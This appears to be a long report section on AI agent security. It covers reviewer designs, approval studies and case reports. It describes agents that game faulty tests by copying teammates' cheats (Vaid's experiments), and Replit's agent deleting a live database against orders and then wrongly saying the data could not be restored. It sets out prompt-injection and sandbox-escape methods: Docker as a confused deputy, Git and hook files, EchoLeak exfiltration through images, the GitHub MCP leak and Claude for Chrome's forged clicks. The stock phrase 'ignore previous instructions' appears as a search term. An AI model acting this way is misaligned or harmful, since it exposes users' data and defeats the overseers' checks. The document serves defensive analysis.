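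Google also limits what its overseer reads. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a User Alignment Critic that receives only metadata about each action the browser agent proposes, and no unfiltered web content. Parker concedes the critic has less context, but argues that its job is simpler because it only has to approve or reject. A web page can still influence the critic indirectly, since the model that proposes the action has read the page.

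OpenAI gives its reviewer more information. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews actions outside the sandbox of Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI's documentation says that this reviewer typically reads the user's messages, the agent's updates, and relevant tool calls and outputs. It may therefore be able to tell where a job name came from, but it can also be exposed to hostile text in a tool's output.

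Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on 72 injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is poor evidence that an overseer works better when it sees less, because auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time even with no reviewer or other added safeguards. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol with full access succeeded 19.03% of the time, and Auto-review cut that by more than two-thirds.

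### What people approve

These automated reviewers replace a person clicking "approve". Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. OpenAI reports that Auto-review approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, so an approval rate alone gives little idea of how good the review is.

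To test how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

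The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little at stake, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also published these results to support making auto mode the default. Even so, the gap is very large. The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may review a whole plan more carefully than they review each command, but they may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

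The testers at least saw the dangerous command itself. Someone who reads just the agent's summary learns only what the agent believes or chooses to report. Suppose Ana's assistant asks, "Pay your plumber 240 euros for the boiler repair?" The repair was real, so Ana would probably say yes, and the forger would get the money. Ordinary software could instead build the question from the payment order and its provenance records, so that Ana sees where the account number came from. *Gaming the Judge* supports this approach, though its judges were models, and people may check an agent's report differently.

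The reliability of a confirmation request also depends on what triggers it. Chrome compares each site with a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and requires the user's confirmation before the agent opens one. Parker says that the agent "will try to pause" and ask before it makes a purchase or sends a message. This second kind of confirmation depends on the agent's judgement, so it is least reliable when someone has misled the agent.

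### Agents that see a teammate cheat

An overseer's verdict can also influence other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to write code to fit particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Cheating meant passing the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer it required.

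In some conditions, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No team | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
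| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with an honest teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one.

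Differences in reach can't explain these results, because the agents had the same five tools whether or not they saw a cheat. Authority to instruct doesn't explain them either, because the accepted code contained no order and the agents' instructions forbade cheating. In one experiment, the cheating teammate recommended its method in the chat, but about as many agents cheated without the message (54) as with it (53 of 84). Training a model to rank instructions by source therefore wouldn't address the problem directly.

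The agents were also right that the check had accepted the code, and a provenance system would correctly trace the label to the team's own software. Vaid argues that the agents treated acceptance as evidence of what the group allowed. Of 68 lone agents given a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated, though they had seen no teammate's code. Of 68 agents with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 cheated.

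Evidence about norms is only part of the explanation, because agents can also learn from a teammate's cheat how to pass a test that honest code can't. When Vaid removed the labels from the record but kept the sentence about acceptance, the number of agents that cheated fell only from 81 to 74 out of 84. The AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw its verdicts still cheated. Vaid also looked for signs of perceived permission inside a small open model. An accepted cheat produced a stronger signal than an unlabelled one, but the confidence intervals overlap, so this result adds little evidence.

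The effect can outlast the task, though evidently not in every setting. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with nothing in the record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose record had been empty from the start. When fresh agents took on the second problem with only the notes of an agent that had seen a cheat, 39% cheated. In larger networks of 256 agents, an unlabelled cheat spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

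The experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Still, the results give designers a reason to control what agents on a team can read as well as what they can do. A system could delete rejected cheats from the shared record, though Vaid hasn't tested whether that stops cheating from spreading. Vaid also recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. An agent can't fit its code to test inputs it can't read, so this limit on access would make the "accepted" label better evidence for the other agents.

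## Case reports from deployed agents

Vaid's agents cheated in a test where nobody lost anything. Outside such tests, developers run agents on laptops that hold their passwords, and companies connect agents to years of email. When a protection fails there, whoever finds the failure often publishes an account of it. Three questions apply to each account: which limits on the agent's reach were in force, whether they held, and whose text or signal the system trusted.

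Most of the case reports describe demonstrations in which security researchers attacked test projects or their own accounts. These demonstrations show that a failure was possible in a real product, but not that it affected anyone.

### Gaps in the sandbox

In July 2026 Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI agents, published seven ways around the sandboxes and approval rules of four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) sorts the findings by technique, but they can also be sorted by whether the boundary itself had a gap or the agent stayed inside it and wrote a permitted file that a trusted program outside then ran.

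All four agents work in a project folder on the developer's computer. The sandbox usually lets the agent change files in that folder and protects the rest of the machine. The agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, such as the README file that introduces a software package. If the agent believes planted text, the sandbox is supposed to contain the damage.

Antigravity's sandbox on the Mac uses a profile, a set of rules the operating system enforces about what a program may do. A profile can forbid everything except what the agent needs, or permit everything except known dangers. Lisichkin (2026), in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*, found that Google had chosen the second kind and had left at least one dangerous operation off the forbidden list.

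The escape also defeated a provenance label. macOS tags files that a sandboxed program creates, and its application launch service refuses to run tagged files. Some storage can't hold the tag, and Antigravity's profile didn't stop the agent from using it. The launch service therefore ran the agent's program outside the sandbox, with the user's full permissions. *MemLineage* had found a similar weakness in FIDES, whose labels disappear at the end of each run. Both systems labeled the data correctly but lost the label when the data moved somewhere that didn't keep it.

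This attack works only if the user has turned off Secure Mode, which is on by default, and has let the agent run commands without approval. Lisichkin expects people to stop requiring approval when they get tired of clicking "approve". He recommends a profile that starts by forbidding everything, and admits that it will break things in the first week.

Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI already had profiles of that stricter kind. Lisichkin (2026) got past all three in *One Docker socket to rule them all* by using Docker Desktop, a common program that runs other software in enclosed environments. Docker runs outside the agent's sandbox and can read and write the user's whole home folder. The sandboxes stopped the agent from writing there, but with network access switched on, they let it send requests to Docker. Docker then acted as a confused deputy, changing the files on the agent's behalf.

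The three vendors got nearly the same report and disagreed about whether it described a flaw. Cursor rated it high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational because its current permission system blocks access to services like Docker unless the user allows it. The Gemini CLI team answered that its documentation already covers the risk. Pillar's overview lists the finding as fixed, which describes only Cursor's response.

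OpenAI's position is reasonable if users know what they are allowing. An agent allowed to contact Docker can change almost any file the user owns, and few people would guess that from the name of the setting.

Codex keeps a list of commands that it treats as harmless and runs outside the sandbox without asking the user. The list included a command that displays past changes in Git, the program developers use to track versions of their code. With certain options, that command can also write a file. *GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026) describes how the agent used it to change the project's Git settings so that a later, equally ordinary command started the attacker's program.

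In Fogel's demonstration, a user asks Codex for help with a changelog and points it to outside documentation that contains the planted text. Codex correctly stops to ask for approval before running a download command that isn't on the list, but it runs the listed Git command without asking. OpenAI rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10 for severity and fixed it four weeks after the report. Progent's rules on arguments are meant to address gaps like this one.

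According to Fogel, an earlier version of Codex had a flaw in which it took the name of its working folder from the model's own output and used that name to decide where the model could write. The model's output in effect set the size of its own sandbox. Progent's update step has a milder form of this problem, because a model that has read strangers' text helps to set the limits there too.

In *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), an entry in MITRE's public register of software flaws, OpenAI describes another Codex error. Codex judged certain commands safe because its software interpreted part of the PowerShell command language differently from PowerShell itself. If a user opened a project prepared by an attacker and Codex followed the instructions in it, Codex could write a file without asking. Fixing one command had not solved the problem, because the checking software has to interpret each of a great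 many commands exactly as the program that runs it does.

### Permitted files that other programs run

Three of Pillar's findings did not depend on a gap in the limits on the agent's own process. The agent wrote files it was allowed to write, and software outside the sandbox ran them.

Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, describes how an agent in Cursor could get a program to run outside its sandbox. When a project opens, Cursor's bundled Python extension looks for copies of Python in the folder and runs each one to find out its version. The extension works outside the sandbox, but the agent can change those copies, so it could replace one with a different program and the extension would run it. Barring the agent from the folders that usually hold Python wouldn't have helped, because the extension recognises a copy by the files around it, whatever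 the folder is called.

Cursor also accepted settings files in the format of Claude Code, a competing product. These files can contain hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as the end of the agent's turn. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, found that the agent could write a hook and that Cursor would run it without the approval it normally requires for a command. He suspects such compatibility features get less scrutiny because developers concentrate on their own product's settings folder. Cursor scored the flaw 8.5 in its advisory.

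Antigravity had a similar weakness even with Secure Mode on. The agent's writing tools blocked writes to files outside the project and to some sensitive files inside it, but *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026) showed that they allowed writes to a file that lists tasks for the editor to run when the project opens. Those tasks don't run until the user next opens the project, so, as with memory poisoning, the harm can come long after the agent read the text that caused it.

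The remaining finding combines both kinds of failure. Cursor's developers knew that a project's Git settings can start other programs, so they forbade the agent to write to the file that normally holds those settings. But Git allows the settings to be kept elsewhere, and in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, Cohen (2026) showed that the agent could create a project whose settings were in a place the rule didn't cover. Cursor's Git extension then detected the new project and ran the program named in its settings, outside the sandbox.

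In these cases, the agent trusted a stranger's README, or would have in a real attack, and the editor then treated the agent's files as if the developer had written them. For decades that was mostly safe, because a person had usually written or at least chosen the settings in a project. Biba's strict integrity rule would have forbidden the editor from reading those files, because it ran with the user's full permissions and the files came from a less trusted source.

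Lisichkin argues that no list of allowed or forbidden files will close this gap, and that the editor should stop running settings that an agent wrote. He is right that the editor is the better place for the fix, though a stricter list would still block many attacks. His remedy also doesn't cover the most important files, which are the programs the agent was asked to write. The developer will eventually run those outside the sandbox. Reading the code first is what the formal models call endorsement. Without that check, an agent can get out of any sandbox by writing a harmful program and waiting for the developer to run it.

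Cohen and colleagues suggest several measures. One is to record which files came from the user, the repository (the project's stored code and history) and the agent, so that software outside the sandbox can treat them differently. This uses provenance trust to repair a limit on reach. Another is to run the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. The second measure is more reliable where practical, because it doesn't depend on a label that might get lost.

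### What the vendors fixed

Cursor fixed all four findings that affected it, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in its list of harmless commands. Google treated both Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them as difficult to exploit. It said that exploiting the gap in the sandbox profile would require social engineering or a user who trusted a repository containing a prompt injection. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports, citing Neowin, that Google did not patch either flaw.

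Google's reasoning is stronger for the sandbox profile attack, which needs settings most users won't have, than for the task file attack, which defeats the recommended mode and only requires the user to reopen the project. Developers trust unfamiliar repositories every day, which is partly why sandboxes exist.

### An email that Copilot retrieved

Copilot for Microsoft 365, the assistant that RoyChowdhury and colleagues misled with a false sales report, had no tool for sending data outside the company. In 2025 researchers at Aim Labs found a way to get data out anyway, using an attack they named EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives their account. An attacker sends an employee an email, and the attack is "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open or click anything. It takes effect when the employee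 asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves that email along with the company's own files.

Microsoft had protected Copilot in several ways. Only employees could use it. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injections. Software removed outside links from Copilot's replies, and the browser loaded images only from approved sites. Copilot also normally cited the documents behind an answer, which would have pointed the employee to the email.

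The classifier failed because the email addressed its instructions to the person receiving it and never mentioned an AI. The software that removed links missed some written in a less common notation. That mattered because a browser fetches an image as soon as it displays the page, and if the image's address contains a secret, the request sends the secret to the server at that address.

The list of approved sites blocked the attacker's server, but it included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The browser contacted only that approved service, which passed the secret on. Docker was the intermediary for the coding agents. In both cases, the limit correctly controlled what the restricted program could contact, but an approved contact then did what the program couldn't.

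Removing the citation took no technical skill. The email told its reader never to mention the email and gave compliance as the reason. Eve had used much the same trick in the ConfusedPilot experiments.

The researchers wrote one long email with sections on many common workplace subjects, so that an ordinary question about leave or new staff would match some part of it and Copilot would be likely to retrieve it. In the email, they asked for the most sensitive information in the rest of Copilot's context. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text gets a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He proposes detecting such violations because the wording of the email can look like ordinary instructions to staff.

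FIDES's confidentiality labels offer a more dependable way to stop this. A reply that drew on the company's files would carry a label listing who may read them, and the attacker wouldn't be on the list. But the software would also have to treat displaying an image as sending a message, a rule that a designer who listed only Copilot's official tools would have missed.

Aim Labs reported the flaw, which had a severity score of 9.3, in January 2025, and Microsoft finished patching it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call it the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system, but "real-world" refers to the product, not to any victims. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

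### One token for every repository

The attack in the GitHub case did not need to bypass any technical controls. GitHub hosts public and private code repositories, and its MCP server lets agents use an account there. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools.) For *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Invariant Labs set up a test user with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. Anyone can post an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository, and the researchers posted one with planted instructions telling agents to find out more about the author.

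The user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, went through the private repositories and published details from them in a proposed code change on the public repository. These included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

The agent could access the whole account, and the user had permitted every call it made. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but the researchers note that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The access control did not fail, yet an issue written by a stranger steered an agent that could read the private repositories and write to the public one.

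Invariant Labs say that the flaw isn't in GitHub's server code and that GitHub couldn't fix it alone. They recommend limiting an agent to one repository per session, so that once it has opened the public Pacman project, it can't open a private one. This rule would have stopped the leak without anyone having to judge whether an issue was hostile. A token restricted to the public repository would also have stopped it.

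Here limiting the agent's reach works well as a substitute for deciding which sources it should trust, because the attack needed access to two repositories and the task needed only one. But the rule would also block some legitimate work, since developers often have good reason to copy a fix from one repository to another. The researchers, who sell the software that enforces the rule, therefore overstate its benefits when they write that it keeps full functionality within the authorised boundaries. The rule also doesn't protect the agent from a planted issue that asks for a harmful change within the same repository.

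GitHub later added a different protection, software that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets, and gave prompt injection as a reason (GitHub, 2025). The software looks for credentials such as access tokens, which have a recognisable form. It would probably have missed the leak in the demonstration, because a salary and a plan to move abroad have no such form.

### Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome

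In the cases so far, the untrusted material came through a channel that designers already regard with suspicion, such as an email or a README. With Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude act on websites where the user is signed in, the problem was in a trusted channel. The extension treated a signal from another program as the user's own.

In late April 2026 the security company LayerX found that other browser extensions could send Claude for Chrome any instruction. Claude for Chrome accepted whatever came from Anthropic's website, claude.ai, without checking which script on the page had sent it. Anthropic responded in May by restricting outside requests to nine fixed tasks. Three are practice prompts for new users, three involve particular commercial services, and three have Claude read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.

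A click on the claude.ai page starts one of these tasks. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension didn't check. Another extension with permission to run scripts on that page could therefore fake the user's click. Manifold Security reported this in May, and The Hacker News (2026) confirmed it by examining the code of the version current in July.

The list of tasks did stop attackers from writing Claude's instructions. By default, the user also had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but users who had chosen "Act without asking" were not asked for approval. Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 with the approval step and 9.6 without it.

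Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* explains that Anthropic's change restricted which requests could be made, but not who could make them. Zhou and Zhang's yes-or-no release check has the same weakness.

The defences against hostile text don't apply to this flaw, because Anthropic wrote the text. Training a model to rank its sources could even work against the user, since the request appears in the place reserved for the user's instructions. *When Context Gets Root* warned about this kind of labelling error. The flaw was the same whichever Claude model the user selected.

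Manifold also found that the extension's side panel would start with every permission check switched off if its web address contained a certain setting. Anthropic closed this report as informative, arguing that only the extension adds that setting, for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. The argument is accurate, since no outsider could use the setting at the time. But the approval step still depends on nobody finding a way to change that address.

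Anthropic also closed the report about forged clicks, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under LayerX's report, which it said would stay open until it had a complete fix. The Hacker News found no patch as of 14 July. The researchers proposed adding a single line of code that rejects clicks made by scripts. That would block this attack, but the extension would still need a reliable way to tell which program was making a request.

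### Losses without an attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's live database and then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored.

Nobody had planted any text, and the only instructions came from Lemkin, who was entitled to give them. Ana lost her correspondence because the assistant took a vague request too far, whereas Replit's agent acted against a clear order. A perfect record of provenance would not have helped in either case. Lemkin needed an agent without permission to delete live data. His instruction could not replace that restriction, because it worked only if the model followed it. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologised and said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and live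 databases.

Anthropic's 2026 account of Claude Code's auto mode includes a case closer to Ana's, in which an agent asked to "clean up old branches" tried to delete shared copies of code. The request came from a legitimate user, and the agent had the access it needed. Allowing the agent to delete only branches it had created would have prevented the deletion without any judgement about what the user meant. It would also have blocked the deletion if the user did want the shared copies gone, so somebody would have had to approve that separately.

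### Failures that nobody reports

A single demonstration proves that a boundary has a gap, but it can't show how often the gap leads to harm. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* refers to documented incidents over sixteen months, with named victims and several public apologies from vendors. Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't give a rate without the number of tasks agents performed in the same period, and nobody publishes how often an agent read a README, opened a project and did nothing wrong. Docker sells a sandbox for agents, and Pillar, Aim Labs and Invariant Labs sell related products, so all of them have a reason to publish alarming cases. This incentive doesn't make the cases false, and vendors confirmed many of them.

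Attacks that fail usually go unreported. When Fogel submitted the Codex flaw, the staff who screened reports for OpenAI couldn't reproduce it at first because the model refused to follow the planted instruction. He had to explain that the model might comply on another attempt. If he had met the same refusal and given up, the flaw would have remained and nobody would have heard of it. Microsoft's classifier may have stopped thousands of cruder emails before EchoLeak, but the published accounts don't show whether it stopped any.

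In several of Pillar's demonstrations, the researchers typed the instructions to the agent themselves because that is easier to reproduce. They say the same words in a README would also work. That is plausible, given how often adaptive attacks succeed, but it depends on the model. These demonstrations are good evidence of what a persuaded agent could do on the developer's computer, but poor evidence of how easily a stranger could persuade it.

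The selection of case reports probably favours failures in which a program crossed a boundary, because companies pay researchers for showing them and they are easy to demonstrate. An assistant that believed a false message and left a plumber unpaid would have crossed no boundary. Its owner might blame a lost invoice, and no register of software flaws would list the failure.

The table sets out the answers to the three questions for each case.

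| Case | Limits on reach in force | Did they hold? | Whose text or signal the system trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity, sandbox profile | Sandbox that permitted whatever it didn't forbid | No: the list of forbidden operations was incomplete | Planted project text; an untagged file from the agent |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, Docker | Sandbox that forbade whatever it didn't permit | Only for the agent's own process: Docker acted for it | Planted project text; the agent's requests to Docker |
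| Codex, harmless commands | Sandbox and approval, except for listed commands | No: a listed command could write files | Planted documentation |
| Cursor, Git settings | Sandbox with a rule protecting one location | No: Git could keep its settings elsewhere | Planted project text; settings the agent wrote |
| Cursor, Python | Sandbox around the project folder | Yes, for the agent: an extension outside ran its file | Planted project text; a program the agent wrote |
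| Cursor, hooks | Sandbox and approval of commands | Yes, for the agent: Cursor ran its hook outside | Planted project text; settings the agent wrote |
| Antigravity, task file | Secure Mode and a list of protected files | Yes, as written: the editor ran a file not on the list | Planted project text; settings the agent wrote |
| EchoLeak | Employees only; links removed; images from approved sites | No: the link filter missed some links, and an approved site passed data on | An email from outside the company |
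| GitHub MCP | Access to the whole account; approval, often switched off | Yes, but they were too wide to prevent the leak | A stranger's issue on a public repository |
| Claude for Chrome | Nine fixed tasks; approval by default | Yes, unless the user had switched approval off | A script's click, taken for the user's |
| Replit | An instruction to make no changes, with no matching restriction on access | There was no restriction to hold | The user's own instructions, which the agent disobeyed |
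| Claude Code, old branches | Access that included shared copies of code | Access was wider than the task needed | The user's own vague request |

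## Surveys of deployed agents and of the security advice given to their designers

A case report can show that a protection failed, while surveys give a better idea of how many agents depend on similar protections. Researchers have counted the tools that developers give agents, checked who can use those tools, and searched the web for text written to mislead agents.

### Tools that act

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) is the source of the count of 177,436 agent tools that Surapani and colleagues cite. Stein collected MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, from GitHub and the Smithery registry. After Stein removed duplicates, unrated projects and entries that weren't servers, 19,388 remained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted their tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and those that act, for example by editing a file or sending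 an email. Human experts agreed with its labels 81% of the time.

Tools that take actions make up only 36% of those published, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein had download figures for about a fifth of the servers, and a download records an installation, not a tool call. Stein also counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a developer who installs a mail server only to read messages also adds to the count for sending them. The 65% is therefore a poor measure of what agents did, but a better measure of what developers equipped them to do, which is what capability scoping limits.

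The number of servers with payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser, also rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. Stein points out that general-purpose tools are harder to govern. A designer can cap the payments made by a tool that only sends money, but a browser can open Ana's bank, her mailbox and a stranger's website, so a rule that merely allows the browser limits very little.

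### Who can use the tools

Three studies examined how tool servers control access. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found servers through search engines for internet-connected machines and sent each one the protocol's opening message. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, went further and tested how servers behaved when software called them. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, traced how servers decide whether to run a tool, and tried some of the tools to confirm the results.

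Many of the servers use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to an account on another service without sharing a password.

| Study | Sample | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 40.55% offered tools with no authentication | Most of the open servers they looked at were tests or demonstrations |
| Padilla | 414 servers, out of 640 confirmed | 91.8% had no OAuth | A server without OAuth may still require a key |
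| Huang and colleagues | 6,137 servers | 46.4% had missing, cached or reused authorisation | The figure combines several faults of different severity |

Padilla's 91.8% is not the share of servers open to anyone. In the sample that Zhou and colleagues studied, about 70% had no OAuth, but 29% of all servers used a fixed key or token instead. The remaining difference between the two studies' figures may partly reflect that open servers are easier to test than closed ones. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one scan had disappeared three days later, so many were probably short-lived experiments.

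Some of the exposure was still serious. Padilla counted 687 tool instances that could run shell commands without access controls. Zhou and colleagues found that anyone who connected to one company's customer database could query more than 5,000 records. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. They could test only servers that let new programs register automatically, so the result may not hold for all servers with OAuth, but it does show that the presence of a login is weak evidence that the login is secure.

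Huang and colleagues describe a fault like the one in Hardy's compiler. Suppose Ana approves her assistant's use of a mail server, and the server records the approval but not the caller. Another program that can reach the server can then use the same approval to read her mail. The server is the confused deputy here, so no one has to mislead a model.

Servers also hold permissions that their tasks don't need. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to these systems, gives the example of an email summariser that can also send and delete messages, and notes that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined powers of all its tools. It also describes how permissions accumulate when developers add features and never remove the access that old ones needed. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) found that servers often use files, memory, the network and other system resources.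 Much of that use is legitimate, since a tool that indexes documents has to read them. But a summariser doesn't need to delete mail, and its permission to do so made Ana's Case B possible.

### Hidden instructions on the web

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. Their software looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and reviewers then ruled out tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two further sources raised the total to 15,387.

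Few of these injections were attempts to steal from anyone. Of those in Common Crawl, about 81% came from the site's own operators, and the most common template was a request for random numbers. Across all the sources, about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify bots, and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised pages containing the injections. Compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was still visible.

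Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections are direct orders to a model to drop its task. That figure is high partly because they searched for particular phrases. A page with a false account number and no order would contain none of those phrases, so the study can't measure how common false claims are. One template is meant to influence what a model trusts as well as what it does. It appeared on 540 pages of a single site, with text calling the page the authoritative source on its subject and instructing models to trust no other. Eve wrote much the same thing in her false sales report.

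For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google searched several editions of the same archive, sorted the matches with Gemini, and had people check the results. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands. Most attempts at theft or destruction looked like experiments or pranks, and Google found little use of the more advanced methods researchers had published.

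Criminals are showing more interest in attacking agents with hidden instructions. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Notes from Underground*, from the security company Proofpoint, describes tools sold on criminal forums, from about $150 a month, that put hidden instructions in emails, PDFs, web pages and calendar invitations. Proofpoint has seen little actual use of these methods, and suspects that criminals have no reason to change while tricking people still works.

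An agent that browses public websites will therefore seldom meet a capable attack. This is less reassuring for Ana, because her assistant reads email and neither web survey covers email. A forger who knows her address can also write to her directly, however rare injections are on the web.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" (June 2025) is the best-known advice on which permissions not to combine. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists the trifecta's three parts: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The brief also summarises Meta's "Rule of Two" (October 2025) as a proposal that no agent should have all three at once.

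In the brief's example, an email agent receives a stranger's message containing hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. The theft needs all three capabilities, so removing any one prevents it. The designer could accept mail only from trusted senders, restrict which messages the agent can read, or let it write only to approved recipients.

Both proposals limit an agent's reach to make up for the lack of provenance tracking. With reliable labels, software could let Ana's assistant read a stranger's email and still write to her sister, blocking only messages that the stranger's text had influenced. Without them, the software can't tell which messages those are, so the designer assumes that a stranger may have influenced everything the agent does and limits its reach enough to make that influence harmless. The same assumption blocked Ana's rent payment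 under the cautious labelling rule, but here the designer applies it before the agent starts.

That tradeoff is worthwhile when the attack requires a capability that the task doesn't, as in the GitHub case. A rule about repositories is much easier to check than a claim about what influenced a model.

The missing capability has to be missing in practice, though. In EchoLeak, displaying an image was enough to send data out. The rule also has to cover everything an agent remembers. Suppose an agent browses the web without access to private data and saves a note that a stranger planted. The next day, it reads Ana's files and sends email but receives no new untrusted content. Neither session combines all three capabilities on its own, but the note lets the stranger influence the session with the private data. Two agents that share notes can produce the same result.

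Even a perfectly enforced rule leaves Ana with most of her problems, because it addresses only the theft of data. In Case B, an agent that can delete her mail but can't read strangers' messages or contact anyone has just one of the three capabilities, and it could still destroy nine years of correspondence. In Case C, an assistant that can read her mail but can't send anything would still believe that the plumber had been paid.

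Whether the rule prevents the forged payment in Case A depends on what counts as private data. An agent that reads and pays invoices but has no access to Ana's other records appears to satisfy the rule as the Frontier Model Forum states it, and it would pay the forger. A designer could prevent this by treating the power to spend Ana's money as sensitive access. The agent could then not both read strangers' invoices and pay bills unless a person approved each payment.

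Accepting mail only from trusted senders would help in Cases A and C, if the software verified the sender's address. But this rule is based on where a message comes from, and someone has to decide which senders to trust. It would block a genuine invoice from a new plumber and accept mail from a thief who had taken over the old plumber's mailbox.

### Four other sets of advice

David C's December 2025 warning for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also recommends limiting what an agent can reach, because prompt injection may never be fully fixed. That is a sound reason for designers to cap Ana's payments. The warning focuses on what a misled model might do, which can draw attention away from Case B, where nobody misleads the model, but a limit on deletion would work there too.

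OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, defines prompt injection by its influence on the model. In the definition that Proofpoint quotes, a prompt injection is any input that alters a model's behaviour "in unintended or unexpected ways", whether or not anyone meant it to. This covers more than text that a model obeys as an instruction. It includes the forged invoice and the false news of payment, and arguably Ana's own "clear out my old mail", because OWASP includes users who trigger unexpected behaviour by accident. The broad definition is useful for recognising harm, but designers can't use it to work out which remedy each of these three cases needs. Filtering for known injection patterns, which OWASP advises and Khodayari and colleagues did in their search, would catch none of them.

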